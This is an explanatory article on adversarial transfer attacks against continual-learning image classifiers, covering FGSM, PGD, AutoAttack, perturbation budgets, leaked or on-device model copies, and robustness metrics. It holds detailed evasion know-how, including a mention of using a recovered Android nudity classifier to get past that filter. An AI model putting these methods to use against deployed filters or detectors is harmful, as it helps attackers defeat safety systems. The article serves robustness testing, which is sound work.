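# Transfer attacks from a defender's own network against continual learners

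## Adversarial examples, continual learning and the exposed network

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. A continual learner is a model that trains on a sequence of tasks with little or no access to the data from earlier tasks. Research on the two developed largely separately. The topics overlap when an attacker obtains one version of a continual learner, finds small changes to inputs that fool it, and tries the changed inputs on a later version of the same network.

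### Why a small change can alter the answer

A classifier sorts inputs into classes. For example, a neural network for handwritten digits takes the brightness of every pixel and returns ten probabilities, one for each digit. Its answer is the digit with the highest probability. The probabilities it returns for an image depend on its weights, the numbers (often millions of them) that training sets.

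Training uses a measure of error called the loss, often the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. For a picture of a 3, the loss is about 0.1 if the network gives "3" a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gives "3" a probability of 0.1. The training program then computes the gradient, a list of slopes that show how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

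The same calculation works on the input. If the weights are held fixed and the pixels vary instead, the gradient has one slope per pixel. To raise the loss, an attacker brightens the pixels with a positive slope and darkens those with a negative one. The difference between the changed image and the original is the perturbation. Testers limit its size with a perturbation budget, written ε, which usually caps the change to any single pixel. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong answer chosen beforehand. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that a higher loss does not guarantee a wrong answer. Raising the loss is still a sensible approach, because the loss is high when the answer is wrong.

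It is less obvious why changes too small to notice should add up to anything. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the best-known explanation, and they began with a very simple classifier, one that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Write the weights as *w*, the image as *x* and the perturbation as *η*. The score on the changed image is

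*w* · (*x* + *η*) = *w* · *x* + *w* · *η*

If no entry of *η* may exceed ε in size, the attacker raises the score most by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. The score then rises by ε*mn*, where *n* is the number of pixels and *m* is the average size of a weight. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though the cap on each pixel stays the same. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has *n* = 784, so with an average weight size of 0.05 (an invented figure) and ε = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the score rises by 9.8. In a two-class logistic model, that is enough to turn a probability of 1% into one of 99%.

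Real digits behave much like this. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic model to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the original images and 99% of those perturbed with ε = 0.25. That is a quarter of the brightness range, which is not a small change, but people can still read the digits because the original images are almost entirely either ink or no ink. The attack does far more harm than random noise of the same size because it takes the direction of the change from the gradient, while the effects of noise on the score cancel out on average.

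Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to hold. This claim has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it directly and found that an image and its adversarial counterpart usually fall in different linear pieces of the network's function, and that the function bends more often along the gradient direction than along a random one. The linear model explains why many tiny changes can add up, and the gradient remains a good guide to where a network is weak, but the full cause of adversarial examples is still disputed. Wiyatno and colleagues list several rival explanations, including that networks learn statistical regularities of a dataset instead of the concepts a person would use.

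### Direct and transfer attacks

The gradient depends on the weights, so an attacker needs a network's weights to compute it exactly. In a direct attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on the target network itself, while in a transfer attack, they compute it on a separate source model and then use the perturbed input on the target. An attacker who holds the defender's current weights can therefore mount a direct attack, but once the defender updates the network, any attack computed on the old weights is a transfer attack.

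In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an attack "white-box" if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, "black-box" if the attacker has little or none but may be able to send queries and see the answers, and "gray-box" if it falls in between. In the usual transfer attack, as NIST describes it, the attacker trains a substitute network and hopes that it resembles the target. An attacker who has an old copy of the target doesn't need to train a substitute.

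An early experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues gives some idea of how well perturbations carry over between networks. They compared two networks on the digits, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples computed against the network as it learns. Direct attacks caused error rates of 89.4% on the ordinary network and 17.9% on the adversarially trained one. Examples computed on the ordinary network caused 19.6% errors on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than its own examples had, so a direct attack by a quick method is not always the worst case for the defender. Examples computed on the adversarially trained network caused 40.9% errors on the ordinary one, less than half the rate of the direct attack. Perturbations therefore do transfer, but how strongly depends on both networks and on which of them is the source.

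To explain why attacks transfer, NIST cites work in which different models learned overlapping decision boundaries, the borders between inputs that get different answers from a model. Wiyatno and colleagues suggest that models trained on the same data may have learned the same statistics and so "fall into the same traps". Both explanations apply fairly strongly to two versions of one network.

### Ten digits, two at a time

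Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, define continual learning as learning incrementally from data whose distribution changes over time. Each step in the sequence is a stage, and after each stage a new version of the model exists. A standard toy problem, Split MNIST, takes the ten handwritten digits and presents them in five stages of two: first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. (In practice researchers often shuffle which digits go together.)

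*Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings by what the network has to do at the end. In the task-incremental setting, the network is told which pair of digits an image comes from and only has to choose within that pair, for example between a 2 and a 3. In the domain-incremental setting, it isn't told the pair, but the possible answers are the same at every stage, such as "even" or "odd". In the class-incremental setting, it must choose among all the digits so far, so after the last stage it has to tell a 1 from a 2 although it never trained on the two together. Most of the work on transfer attacks between versions uses the class-incremental setting.

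The difficulty in all of them is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of performance on earlier tasks when a network trains on new ones. According to *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), this happens because training on task B changes weights that were important for task A. The network has enough capacity for both tasks, since it can learn them together if their data is mixed. But preserving what a network has already learned tends to make new tasks harder to learn.

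Methods against forgetting fall roughly into three families. The first adds a penalty for changing important weights. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which the 2016 paper introduced, estimates how much each weight matters to earlier tasks and then trains on

total loss = loss on the new task + ½ Σ *Fᵢ* (*θᵢ* − *θᵢ**)²

where *θᵢ* is a weight, *θᵢ** its value at the end of the previous stage and *Fᵢ* its estimated importance. An unimportant weight can move freely, and an important one sits on a stiff spring. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, a replication under the original's title, used digits with rotated or rearranged pixels and found much less forgetting than with plain training, at a slight cost to the learning of new tasks.

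The second family keeps a replay buffer, a small store of earlier training examples, and mixes these into later training. Experience replay, the simplest of these methods, adds the loss on the stored examples to the loss on the new ones. iCaRL, another widely used method, also changes how the network classifies images. *Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss and Bunzel, 2026) explains that iCaRL picks representative images for each class and assigns a new image to the class whose stored images are, on average, nearest to it in the network's internal features. iCaRL also uses distillation, which penalizes the new version of the network when its outputs drift from those of the old version.

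Methods in the third family expand the network. The 2020 review *An Appraisal of Incremental Learning Methods* describes progressive neural networks, which add a new column of layers for each task, with connections from the older columns. DER (dynamically expandable representation) adds a new feature extractor at each stage and freezes the earlier ones.

Van de Ven and colleagues (2022) compared methods from the first two families on Split MNIST. The table gives the final accuracy in percent, averaged over 20 runs. Both replay methods could store 100 images per digit.

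| Training | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, stage by stage | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| Experience replay | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| iCaRL | – | – | 92.5 |
| All data at once | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

A network that recognised only the last two digits it was trained on would have a class-incremental score of about 20%, and EWC hardly improves on that. Van de Ven and colleagues think this is because a penalty on weights, unlike a replay buffer, gives the network no way to compare classes that never appear together in the training data. On a harder benchmark, with 100 classes of small colour images in ten stages of ten, the order was similar but the scores were much lower. EWC scored 8.2%, experience replay 37.6% and training on everything at once 49.8%.

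A network that has forgotten a class will misclassify images of that class even without an attack. An adversarial test that doesn't account for this will count forgetting as vulnerability to attack.

### What an old copy reveals about a new version

Each version of a continual learner starts from the previous version's weights. It usually keeps the architecture and, with a replay buffer, some of the data. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning*, argue that this makes attacks more likely to transfer between versions than between independently trained networks. In their experiments, attacks from an earlier stage were more effective the more closely that stage's model resembled the final one.

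Suppose an update changes the linear classifier's weights from *w* to *w′*, and the attacker still uses the perturbation that was best against *w*. Each weight that kept its sign still moves the score in the direction the attacker wants, as it would with a new perturbation, but each weight that changed sign moves it the other way. If the weights that changed sign make up a tenth of the total absolute value of *w′*, the old perturbation keeps 80% of the effect of a new one. Real networks are more complicated, but this example shows why an update can change many weights and still leave an old attack mostly effective.

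By this reasoning, methods that prevent forgetting may also help the attacker. EWC keeps important weights near their old values. A growing network with frozen extractors keeps exact copies of its older parts, so anyone with the old file has those parts too. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) rely on a similar idea in *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning*. They expect gradients from the first version of the network to stay useful because distillation and related techniques preserve part of them. Their attacker has only that first version and the list of classes, without the training data or any knowledge of how the defender updates the model.

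Learning new classes can also make attacks less likely to transfer, because it shifts the regions of input space that belong to the old classes. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure of most targeted attacks after an update to this drift. A targeted attack has to land in one particular region, so it is more likely than an untargeted one to fail when the regions move. Experiments are needed to determine how this effect balances against the opposing one.

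The risk of transfer also depends on whether the defender uses continual learning at all. Van de Ven and colleagues note in their 2024 chapter that companies tend to retrain the whole network from scratch periodically, despite the cost. The new network then inherits no weights from the old one, though it may well share its architecture and most of its data.

### How an old copy gets out

An employee or an intruder on the defender's servers may leak the model file. If the defender outsources training, the contractor has the model too, as Kluss and Bunzel point out. The defender may also publish the weights of one version and continue training in private. There is then no breach to detect, and every later version derives from the public weights.

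The third way is to ship the model to users' devices. *Robustness of on-device Models* (2021) reports that most model files in Android apps were neither encrypted nor otherwise disguised, so anyone who took an app apart could read them. More recently, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, who work for a security vendor, recovered the classifier that Google supplies to Android phones for detecting nudity in images and used it to get past the filter (*Breaking SafetyCore*, 2025).

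An attacker who has a model's file cannot always attack the model directly. *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps* (2022) collected 245 models from 62,583 real apps and found that existing attack algorithms could directly attack only 6.53% of them, though its own tools raised that to 47.35%. Those figures reflect the software of 2022, and a defender would be unwise to rely on the remaining obstacles. It is safer to assume that attackers have any version installed on users' phones and will still have it after the defender replaces it.

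### Evasion and poisoning

In the attack described so far, the attacker changes the inputs to a network already in use and does not touch its training. NIST calls this evasion and distinguishes it from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training process, most often by altering some of the data. Continual learners are open to poisoning at every stage, because every stage brings new data. In the "catastrophic learning" attacks of Kluss and Bunzel, for example, the attacker manipulates the training data of one stage so that the network fails to learn that stage or a later one properly.

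A test for evasion leaves the training data clean and perturbs only the inputs that the finished model receives. If the system also trains on inputs it collects in use, the tester has to keep perturbed images out of the next stage's training data. If any got in, the result would no longer measure evasion alone.

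## Setting the attacker's access and budget, and computing the perturbation

The outcome of an evasion test depends on the access and budget the tester gives the attacker. Testers should set both before computing any perturbations, because afterwards they would be tempted to report whichever setting makes the defence look good.

### Which networks the attacker holds

The defender's current weights are the most useful thing an attacker can have, because they permit a direct attack. A tester should run a direct attack even when the concern is an old leaked copy, because a transfer rate is hard to interpret without it. If old perturbations fool the new version 40% of the time and a direct attack succeeds 95% of the time, the update has blocked more than half of the attacks that could otherwise succeed, but if a direct attack succeeds only 42% of the time, it has blocked almost none.

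More often the attacker has one earlier version of the network. Kim and Lee give their attacker the weights from a single stage and use the perturbed images to attack the final version, while Liu and colleagues always give theirs the first version. An attacker with an old copy poses a different threat from one with a recent copy, so a tester who tries only one should say which.

An attacker may also collect every version, which is the natural assumption for a model inside a phone app. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) defines AT(M₁ → M₂) as the rate at which attacks computed on version 1 carry over to version 2, and AT({M₁, …, Mᵢ} → Mᵢ₊₁) as the rate when the attacker has all versions up to *i*. An attacker with several versions can look for a perturbation that fools them all, for example by following the gradient of their average loss. Ding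 and colleagues also consider a "highly cautious" attacker, who submits a perturbed image only if it fools every old version. That attacker makes fewer attempts, each more likely to succeed, so the tester has to state which images count as attempts.

A fresh copy of the target, trained with the same recipe but another random seed, has the same architecture and training data but different starting weights. An attacker would need that data to train one, and many don't have it. The copy is mainly useful as a control for attacks from an earlier version of the target. It shares no inherited weights with the current version, so the difference between the fresh copy's transfer rate and the earlier version's estimates how much those weights help the attacker. For a continual learner, the fresh copy has to go through the same training stages in the same order. Ding and colleagues include such copies,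 as does *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017).

The weakest attacker considered here has only the public network from which the defender started. Many image classifiers begin as a network that anyone can download, which the defender then trains further on their own classes. The public network usually has no outputs for those classes, so the attacker cannot compute the defender's loss on it. The attacker can instead train a new output layer on their own images, or perturb an image so that the network's internal features move as far as possible from their original values.

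Besides the weights, an evaluation has to fix the attacker's query access and knowledge of the classes. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines the usual transfer setting as one in which the attacker knows everything about the source and sends no queries to the target while computing the perturbation. An attacker who can query the target is stronger, because they can try several perturbations and keep the one that works. Liu and colleagues generously give their attacker the full list of classes, including those the defender has yet to add. Kim and Lee attack only images from classes that the source version had already learned. An early version may have no output for a later class, which leaves the attacker no loss to raise.

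A software error can also make the source and target the same network. The supposed transfer attack is then a direct attack, and the tester reports a high success rate that has nothing to do with transfer. This can easily happen with a continual learner if a training script overwrites the saved file of an earlier stage. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026), a study of transfer between image classifiers, uses scripts that stop if the same network appears as both source and target, a check worth copying for continual learners.

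### What the attacker wants

An untargeted attack is the right test if any error hurts the defender, as it might with a network that reads road signs. Someone trying to get malware past a detector with many categories needs one particular wrong answer, "harmless", so that attack is targeted. With only two classes, the two attacks are the same because each input has only one wrong answer. The difference grows as a continual learner adds classes, because each new class gives only the untargeted attacker another way to succeed.

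The tester must also decide whether the attacker computes a separate perturbation for each image or a single one for all images, called a universal perturbation. The attacker can add a universal perturbation to any new image without running the source network again. For a linear classifier, the two choices give the same perturbation, because the best one depends only on the weights. In a deep network, the gradient changes from image to image, so no single perturbation is best for every image.

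Liu and colleagues study a targeted, universal attack. They look for the perturbation *δ* that minimizes the average loss for the target class over many images, with every entry of *δ* within the budget. Kim and Lee study untargeted attacks with a separate perturbation for each image. The success rates from these two studies would not be comparable even if everything else about them were the same.

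### The perturbation budget

Most of this work measures a perturbation by its largest change to any pixel, which mathematicians call its L∞ ("L-infinity") norm. The images within a budget ε of the original *x* form the L∞ ball around it:

*B*(*x*, ε) = { *x′* : |*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ ε for every *i* }

In a colour image, *i* runs over the red, green and blue values of every pixel. The new values must also stay within the valid range, here 0 to 1. The ball is shaped like a box, and at its corners every value has changed by the full ε.

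On MNIST's handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues and Kim and Lee both use ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, the usual budget is 8/255 (0.031), or 8 brightness levels out of 255. Jiang and Chen allow 16/255 (0.063) on the larger photographs of ImageNet, and Liu and colleagues allow 32/255 (0.125), which they describe as standard for transfer attacks. In one paper, Ding and colleagues use 0.03 for CIFAR-10, 0.05 for images of skin cancer and 0.25 for faces.

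Results at different budgets are not comparable, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, and more. Liu and colleagues' attack had an average success rate of 77.37% at 32/255, 68.48% at 24/255 and 54.15% at 16/255. A rival attack that scored 60% at 16/255 would therefore be better than theirs, even though 60% is lower than their result at 32/255. Rescaling the figures does not make them comparable, since success does not rise in proportion to the budget.

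The same ε has different effects on different datasets. A change of 0.3 leaves a digit readable but would badly damage most photographs. The cleanest solution is to run each attack at several budgets and report all the results.

A coding error can also make the budget smaller than intended. Many programs rescale pixel values before passing them to the network, often by dividing them by a standard deviation of about 0.25. If the attack applies ε = 8/255 to the rescaled values, the image changes by only about 2/255, and the network looks more robust than it is. Testers should therefore measure the largest change in the final image on the original pixel scale.

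### One gradient step

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which spends the whole budget in one step:

*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ *L*(*θₛ*, *x*, *y*))

Here *L* is the loss, *θₛ* the weights of the source model, *y* the correct class and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, +1 or −1. The attacker moves every pixel by ε in that direction and clips the result to between 0 and 1. For a targeted attack, they replace *y* with the target class and subtract the step, which lowers the loss for that class. The formula doesn't use the target model, so in a transfer attack the attacker gives *x′* to the target without knowing whether it will work.

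A linear classifier with four inputs can show when the attack works. It classifies an image correctly if its score is above 0. The image is *x* = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5) and the budget is ε = 0.1. Version 1 has the weights (2, −1, 1, −2), so its score is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 0.3.

To lower the score, the attacker moves each input by 0.1 against the sign of its weight, which gives the perturbation (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1). The score falls by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 1 + 2) = 0.6, to −0.3, and version 1 misclassifies the image. The defender then updates the classifier, and the attacker tries the same perturbed image on two possible new versions.

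| Version | Weights | Score on the original image | Score with the old perturbation | Score after a direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1, 1, −2) | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 2 | (2, −0.5, −0.5, −1) | 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| 3 | (1, 1, −1, −0.5) | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

The old attack still works against version 2. Only the third weight has changed sign, so three of the four changes still lower the score, and the old perturbation has 75% of the effect of a new one. Against version 3, it raises the image's score instead, because two weights have changed sign and they outweigh the other two. Version 3 is still not robust, because a direct attack defeats it easily, but a test that used only the old perturbation would miss this.

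Transfer therefore depends on how far the gradients of the two versions agree. For a linear score the gradient is just the list of weights. If *gₛ* is the gradient of the source and *gₜ* that of the target, the share of a direct attack's effect that survives a sign step is

agreement = Σ sign(*gₛ,ᵢ*) *gₜ,ᵢ* / Σ |*gₜ,ᵢ*|

The agreement is 1 if all the signs match and negative if the attack backfires. It is 0.75 for version 2 and −0.14 for version 3. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients, a more familiar measure, is 0.81 for version 2 and 0.18 for version 3. The cosine is positive for version 3 even though the attack fails there, because it uses the sizes of the source's slopes, which FGSM discards. Agreement computed with signs is therefore the better measure for attacks that use signs.

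The budget also affects the test result. A direct attack on version 2 succeeds once ε exceeds 0.0625, but the old perturbation needs ε above 0.083. The update would therefore seem to have stopped the old attack in a test at ε = 0.07, and to have done nothing in a test at ε = 0.1. The old perturbation fails against version 3 at any budget, because a larger step in the old direction only raises the score further.

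*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, shows two logistic models trained on different subsets of the digits 3 and 7. The models learned similar weights, so their adversarial examples were also similar. Mądry and colleagues found that when they made their networks larger, the gradients of source and target became less correlated and transfer attacks became less effective.

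A deep network's gradients change from point to point, so gradient agreement alone does not determine whether an attack that moves some distance from the input will transfer. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries and found it small in arbitrary directions as well as adversarial ones. An attack that goes well past the source model's boundary can therefore cross the target's too, even if the two models' gradients agree only roughly. But Tramèr and colleagues also constructed cases in which transfer fails, so a tester cannot assume that an attack will transfer.

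### Many small steps

FGSM follows the gradient at the original image, which may have changed by the end of the step. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier defence that scored 70% at a budget of 0.7, with FGSM as the only attack. An attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can recognise, so the 70% score was due to a weak attack.

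Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient as it goes:

*x*⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( *x*⁽ᵗ⁾ + *α* · sign(∇ₓ *L*(*θₛ*, *x*⁽ᵗ⁾, *y*)) )

where *α* is the step size and Π, the projection, moves any pixel that has left the ball back to its edge. In practice the attacker does the following:

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point in the ball around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the source's loss at the current image.
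3. Move every pixel by *α* in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value, or outside the range 0 to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the planned number of steps is complete.

With ε = 0.03 and *α* = 0.01, for example, a pixel that starts at 0.50 reaches 0.53 after three steps in the same direction. It stays there unless its slope changes sign, which moves it back down.

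A random start lets the attacker explore other parts of the ball, and several restarts cover more of it. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were all very similar. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD. Restarts still made some difference, as their adversarially trained digit network was 95.6% accurate against FGSM, 93.2% against one PGD run of 40 steps, and 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps. In a transfer test, the attacker has to choose one image from all these runs without seeing the target's output, so the sensible choice is the image with the highest loss on the source (or on several old versions, if the attacker has them).

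### Step size

Many studies of transfer set the step size to ε divided by the number of steps, *K*. This keeps the image inside the ε-ball but leaves part of the budget unused, because a pixel can reach the edge only if all *K* steps push it the same way. With ten steps, a pixel pushed one way seven times and the other way three times ends up only 0.4ε from its starting value.

A random start makes this worse. A pixel that starts at +ε when the attack needs it at −ε must travel 2ε but can cover only ε. Even if the slopes never change sign, the average pixel ends up only three quarters of the way to the edge. The table shows how far a pixel could travel in several published set-ups, including the ten-step attack that *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025) uses to train continual learners.

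| Study and data | ε | Steps × step size | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 40 × 0.01 | 1.33ε |
| Kim and Lee, MNIST | 0.3 | 40 × 0.0075 | 1ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 20 × 2/255 | 5ε |
| Cho and colleagues, CIFAR (training) | 8/255 | 10 × 2/255 | 2.5ε |
| Kim and Lee, CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 10 × 0.8/255 | 1ε |
| Jiang and Chen, ImageNet | 16/255 | 10 × 2/255 | 1.25ε |

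Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, tested how this choice affects transfer between ImageNet classifiers at ε = 16/255. When they kept the step size fixed and added steps, more attacks transferred. When they kept the number of steps fixed and made each step larger, transfer also improved, especially if there were few steps. The iterative attack transferred less well than FGSM at first, but better once it had enough steps. They link this partly to the overall size of the perturbation, since FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε, whereas an iterative attack with small steps moves many pixels by less.

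Kim and Lee's PGD results are thus best read as a lower limit on what an attacker could do. Their attack may have been weak, since direct PGD beat FGSM for only one of four training methods on the final versions of the digit classifiers. As a rule of thumb, the step sizes should add up to at least 2ε, so that any pixel can cross the whole ball. The tester can then double the number of steps and check that the success rate hardly changes on both the source and the target.

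Random starts can also reduce transfer when the attack takes very few steps. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that perturbations from a single-step attack transferred at a much lower rate when a random step of half the budget came first. This is because a single gradient step cannot undo a bad start the way a long PGD run can.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

A tester who picks the step size, the loss and the number of restarts by hand can easily end up with a weak attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to remove those choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a network as fooled on an image if any of them succeeds.

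The first part, APGD-CE, is PGD with an automatic step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. It takes 100 steps, with an initial step size of 2ε, and adds momentum, so that each move continues part of the previous one. At set checkpoints, if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far. This lets the attack explore the ball with long steps before refining the result with shorter ones.

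The second part, targeted APGD-DLR, changes the loss. Cross-entropy has a weakness: when a network is almost certain of the correct class, the gradient becomes so small that the computer may round it to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. The network need not be robust for this to happen. It is enough for its raw output scores to be large. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids the problem by dividing one difference between scores by another:

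DLR = −(*z_y* − max *zᵢ*) / (*z*₍₁₎ − *z*₍₃₎)

Here *z_y* is the score of the correct class, max *zᵢ* is the highest score of any other class, and *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If all the scores become ten times larger, the ratio stays the same. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

FAB, the third part, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer and succeeds if that perturbation fits within ε. It also aims at nine classes in turn. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduced the method and describes restarts from new points sampled at half the distance of the best perturbation found so far. The fourth part, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries per image. In a transfer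 test, these queries go to the source, so they do not break the rule against querying the target.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published defences without random components and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases. One network had a robust accuracy of 89.48% against APGD-CE but 0% against APGD-DLR, so the conjecture that plain PGD is close to the best gradient attack does not hold for every network. Changing the loss had a larger effect than automating the step size. Averaged over 43 networks, the automatic step size lowered robust accuracy from 54.84% to 54.00%, and switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered it further to 48.53%.

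AutoAttack's standard settings may not work on early versions of a continual learner, which can have too few outputs. The targeted DLR loss uses the fourth-highest score, so it is undefined for a network with fewer than four outputs, and targeting nine wrong classes requires ten classes in total. After the first stage of Split MNIST, the network may have only two outputs. A tester who changes the settings only for early stages is not running the same attack at every stage.

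### Why the strongest direct attack can transfer badly

AutoAttack, which measures how often a network fails under direct attack, does not necessarily produce the best perturbations for a transfer attack. In all eight settings of Kim and Lee, it was the strongest direct attack or tied for strongest, but it never did better than FGSM when transferred from earlier stages.

One likely reason is that AutoAttack stops too soon. As Kim and Lee describe it, AutoAttack returns the first adversarial example that succeeds, however narrowly it fools the source. FAB deliberately keeps its examples near the boundary. Croce and Hein left it out of their tests on classifiers with random components because even a small variation in the classifier is likely to make such examples fail. A training stage can change a classifier much more than that.

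In the four-input classifier, version 1 starts to fail at ε = 0.05, so an attack that seeks the smallest change stops just beyond that. The same perturbation lowers version 2's score only from 0.25 to 0.10, and its answer stays correct. An attack that uses the full budget of 0.1 defeats both versions. The two attacks have the same success rate on version 1 and differ only in the transfer test.

The tester should also check what the software returns when all four parts fail on the source. If it returns the original image, the transfer test will count that unchanged image as an attack the target resisted.

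The older explanation is overfitting. According to *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), single-step attacks fit the source network too loosely to fool it reliably, while iterative attacks fit its weights so closely that the results rarely transfer. Results from Mądry and colleagues partly fit this explanation. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 56.1% accuracy under direct FGSM and 46.8% under a 30-step attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares the score of the correct class with that of its closest rival. When they computed the attacks on an independently trained copy instead, FGSM was the more effective of the two, leaving 67.0% accuracy compared with 78.7% for the 30-step attack. But 7-step PGD with ordinary cross-entropy lowered accuracy more than FGSM in both tests, so extra steps alone do not explain the reversal.

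Zhang and colleagues dispute that strength and transfer conflict. They measure strength by how far the correct class falls in the network's ranking of all classes, not just by whether it loses first place. By that measure, attacks that were stronger on the source were also stronger on the target. They blame the usual losses, which favour fooling the source quickly over pushing the image far from its class. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.64 and two others 0.29 and 0.07, cross-entropy pushes up the scores of the two rivals in proportion to their probabilities, so most of the push goes to the closer one. Their alternative subtracts the average cross-entropy over all classes from this loss, which pushes both rivals up equally and moves the image directly away from the correct class.

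Both accounts fit much of the evidence and lead to similar advice. A transfer attack should use the full budget and continue after it has fooled the source network. A tester should include FGSM and a long PGD run alongside AutoAttack.

Several add-ons are designed to improve transfer, but none is safe to leave on by default. Input diversity, for example, randomly shrinks and pads the image before each gradient computation. Jiang and Chen tested it on ImageNet with an ordinarily trained source and an adversarially trained one. It raised the average transfer rate from 44.0% to 58.6% for the ordinary source, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% for the adversarially trained source. If the exposed version had adversarial training, a tester who left input diversity on would therefore underestimate the attacker.

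A source model's robustness is a poor guide to how well its adversarial examples transfer. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under direct AutoAttack and took one from each tenth of the ranking as a source. Correlations between that accuracy and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. With only ten sources, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance.

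No attack is best for every source, so the tester has to try several. To compare them fairly, the tester can act like an attacker who has several old versions, computing perturbations on version 1, seeing which settings work best on version 2, and only then attacking version 3. If the tester tunes the attack on version 3 itself, the attacker has in effect queried the target.

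## Measuring robustness when the model keeps changing

After running the perturbed images through the target model, the tester converts its answers into a score. The two most common scores rank attacks in the same order when the model is fixed. With a continual learner, however, one score can show robustness improving while the other shows it declining, because the number of images the model gets right without an attack changes from stage to stage.

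### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that a model still gets right after the attacker has perturbed them. The attack success rate (ASR) of an untargeted attack covers only the images that the model gets right when clean, and is the share of these that the attack turns into errors. If *f* is the target model, *x* an image, *y* its correct class and *x′* the perturbed image, then

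robust accuracy = #{ *f*(*x′*) = *y* } / #{ all images }

ASR = #{ *f*(*x*) = *y* and *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y* } / #{ *f*(*x*) = *y* }

where # counts the images that meet the condition. Kim and Lee use this version of ASR because forgetting lowers plain accuracy even when nobody attacks.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 images and attacks the same model before and after it forgets some of what it learned.

| | Before forgetting | After forgetting |
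|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 700 | 300 |
| Fooled by the attack | 420 | 120 |
| ASR | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Right when perturbed | 280 | 180 |
| Robust accuracy | 28% | 18% |

The ASR has improved by a third, while robust accuracy has worsened by more than a third. The model now classifies 400 fewer clean images correctly. Those images are no longer included in the ASR, but they still count as errors in robust accuracy.

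Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy × (1 − ASR), so the two values here are 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The formula assumes that images the model already gets wrong stay wrong. A perturbation from an old version may occasionally push one back into its correct class, but it makes sense to count that image as an error anyway, because an attacker could have left it alone. If a tester reports clean accuracy and ASR for every stage, readers can therefore calculate robust accuracy for each one.

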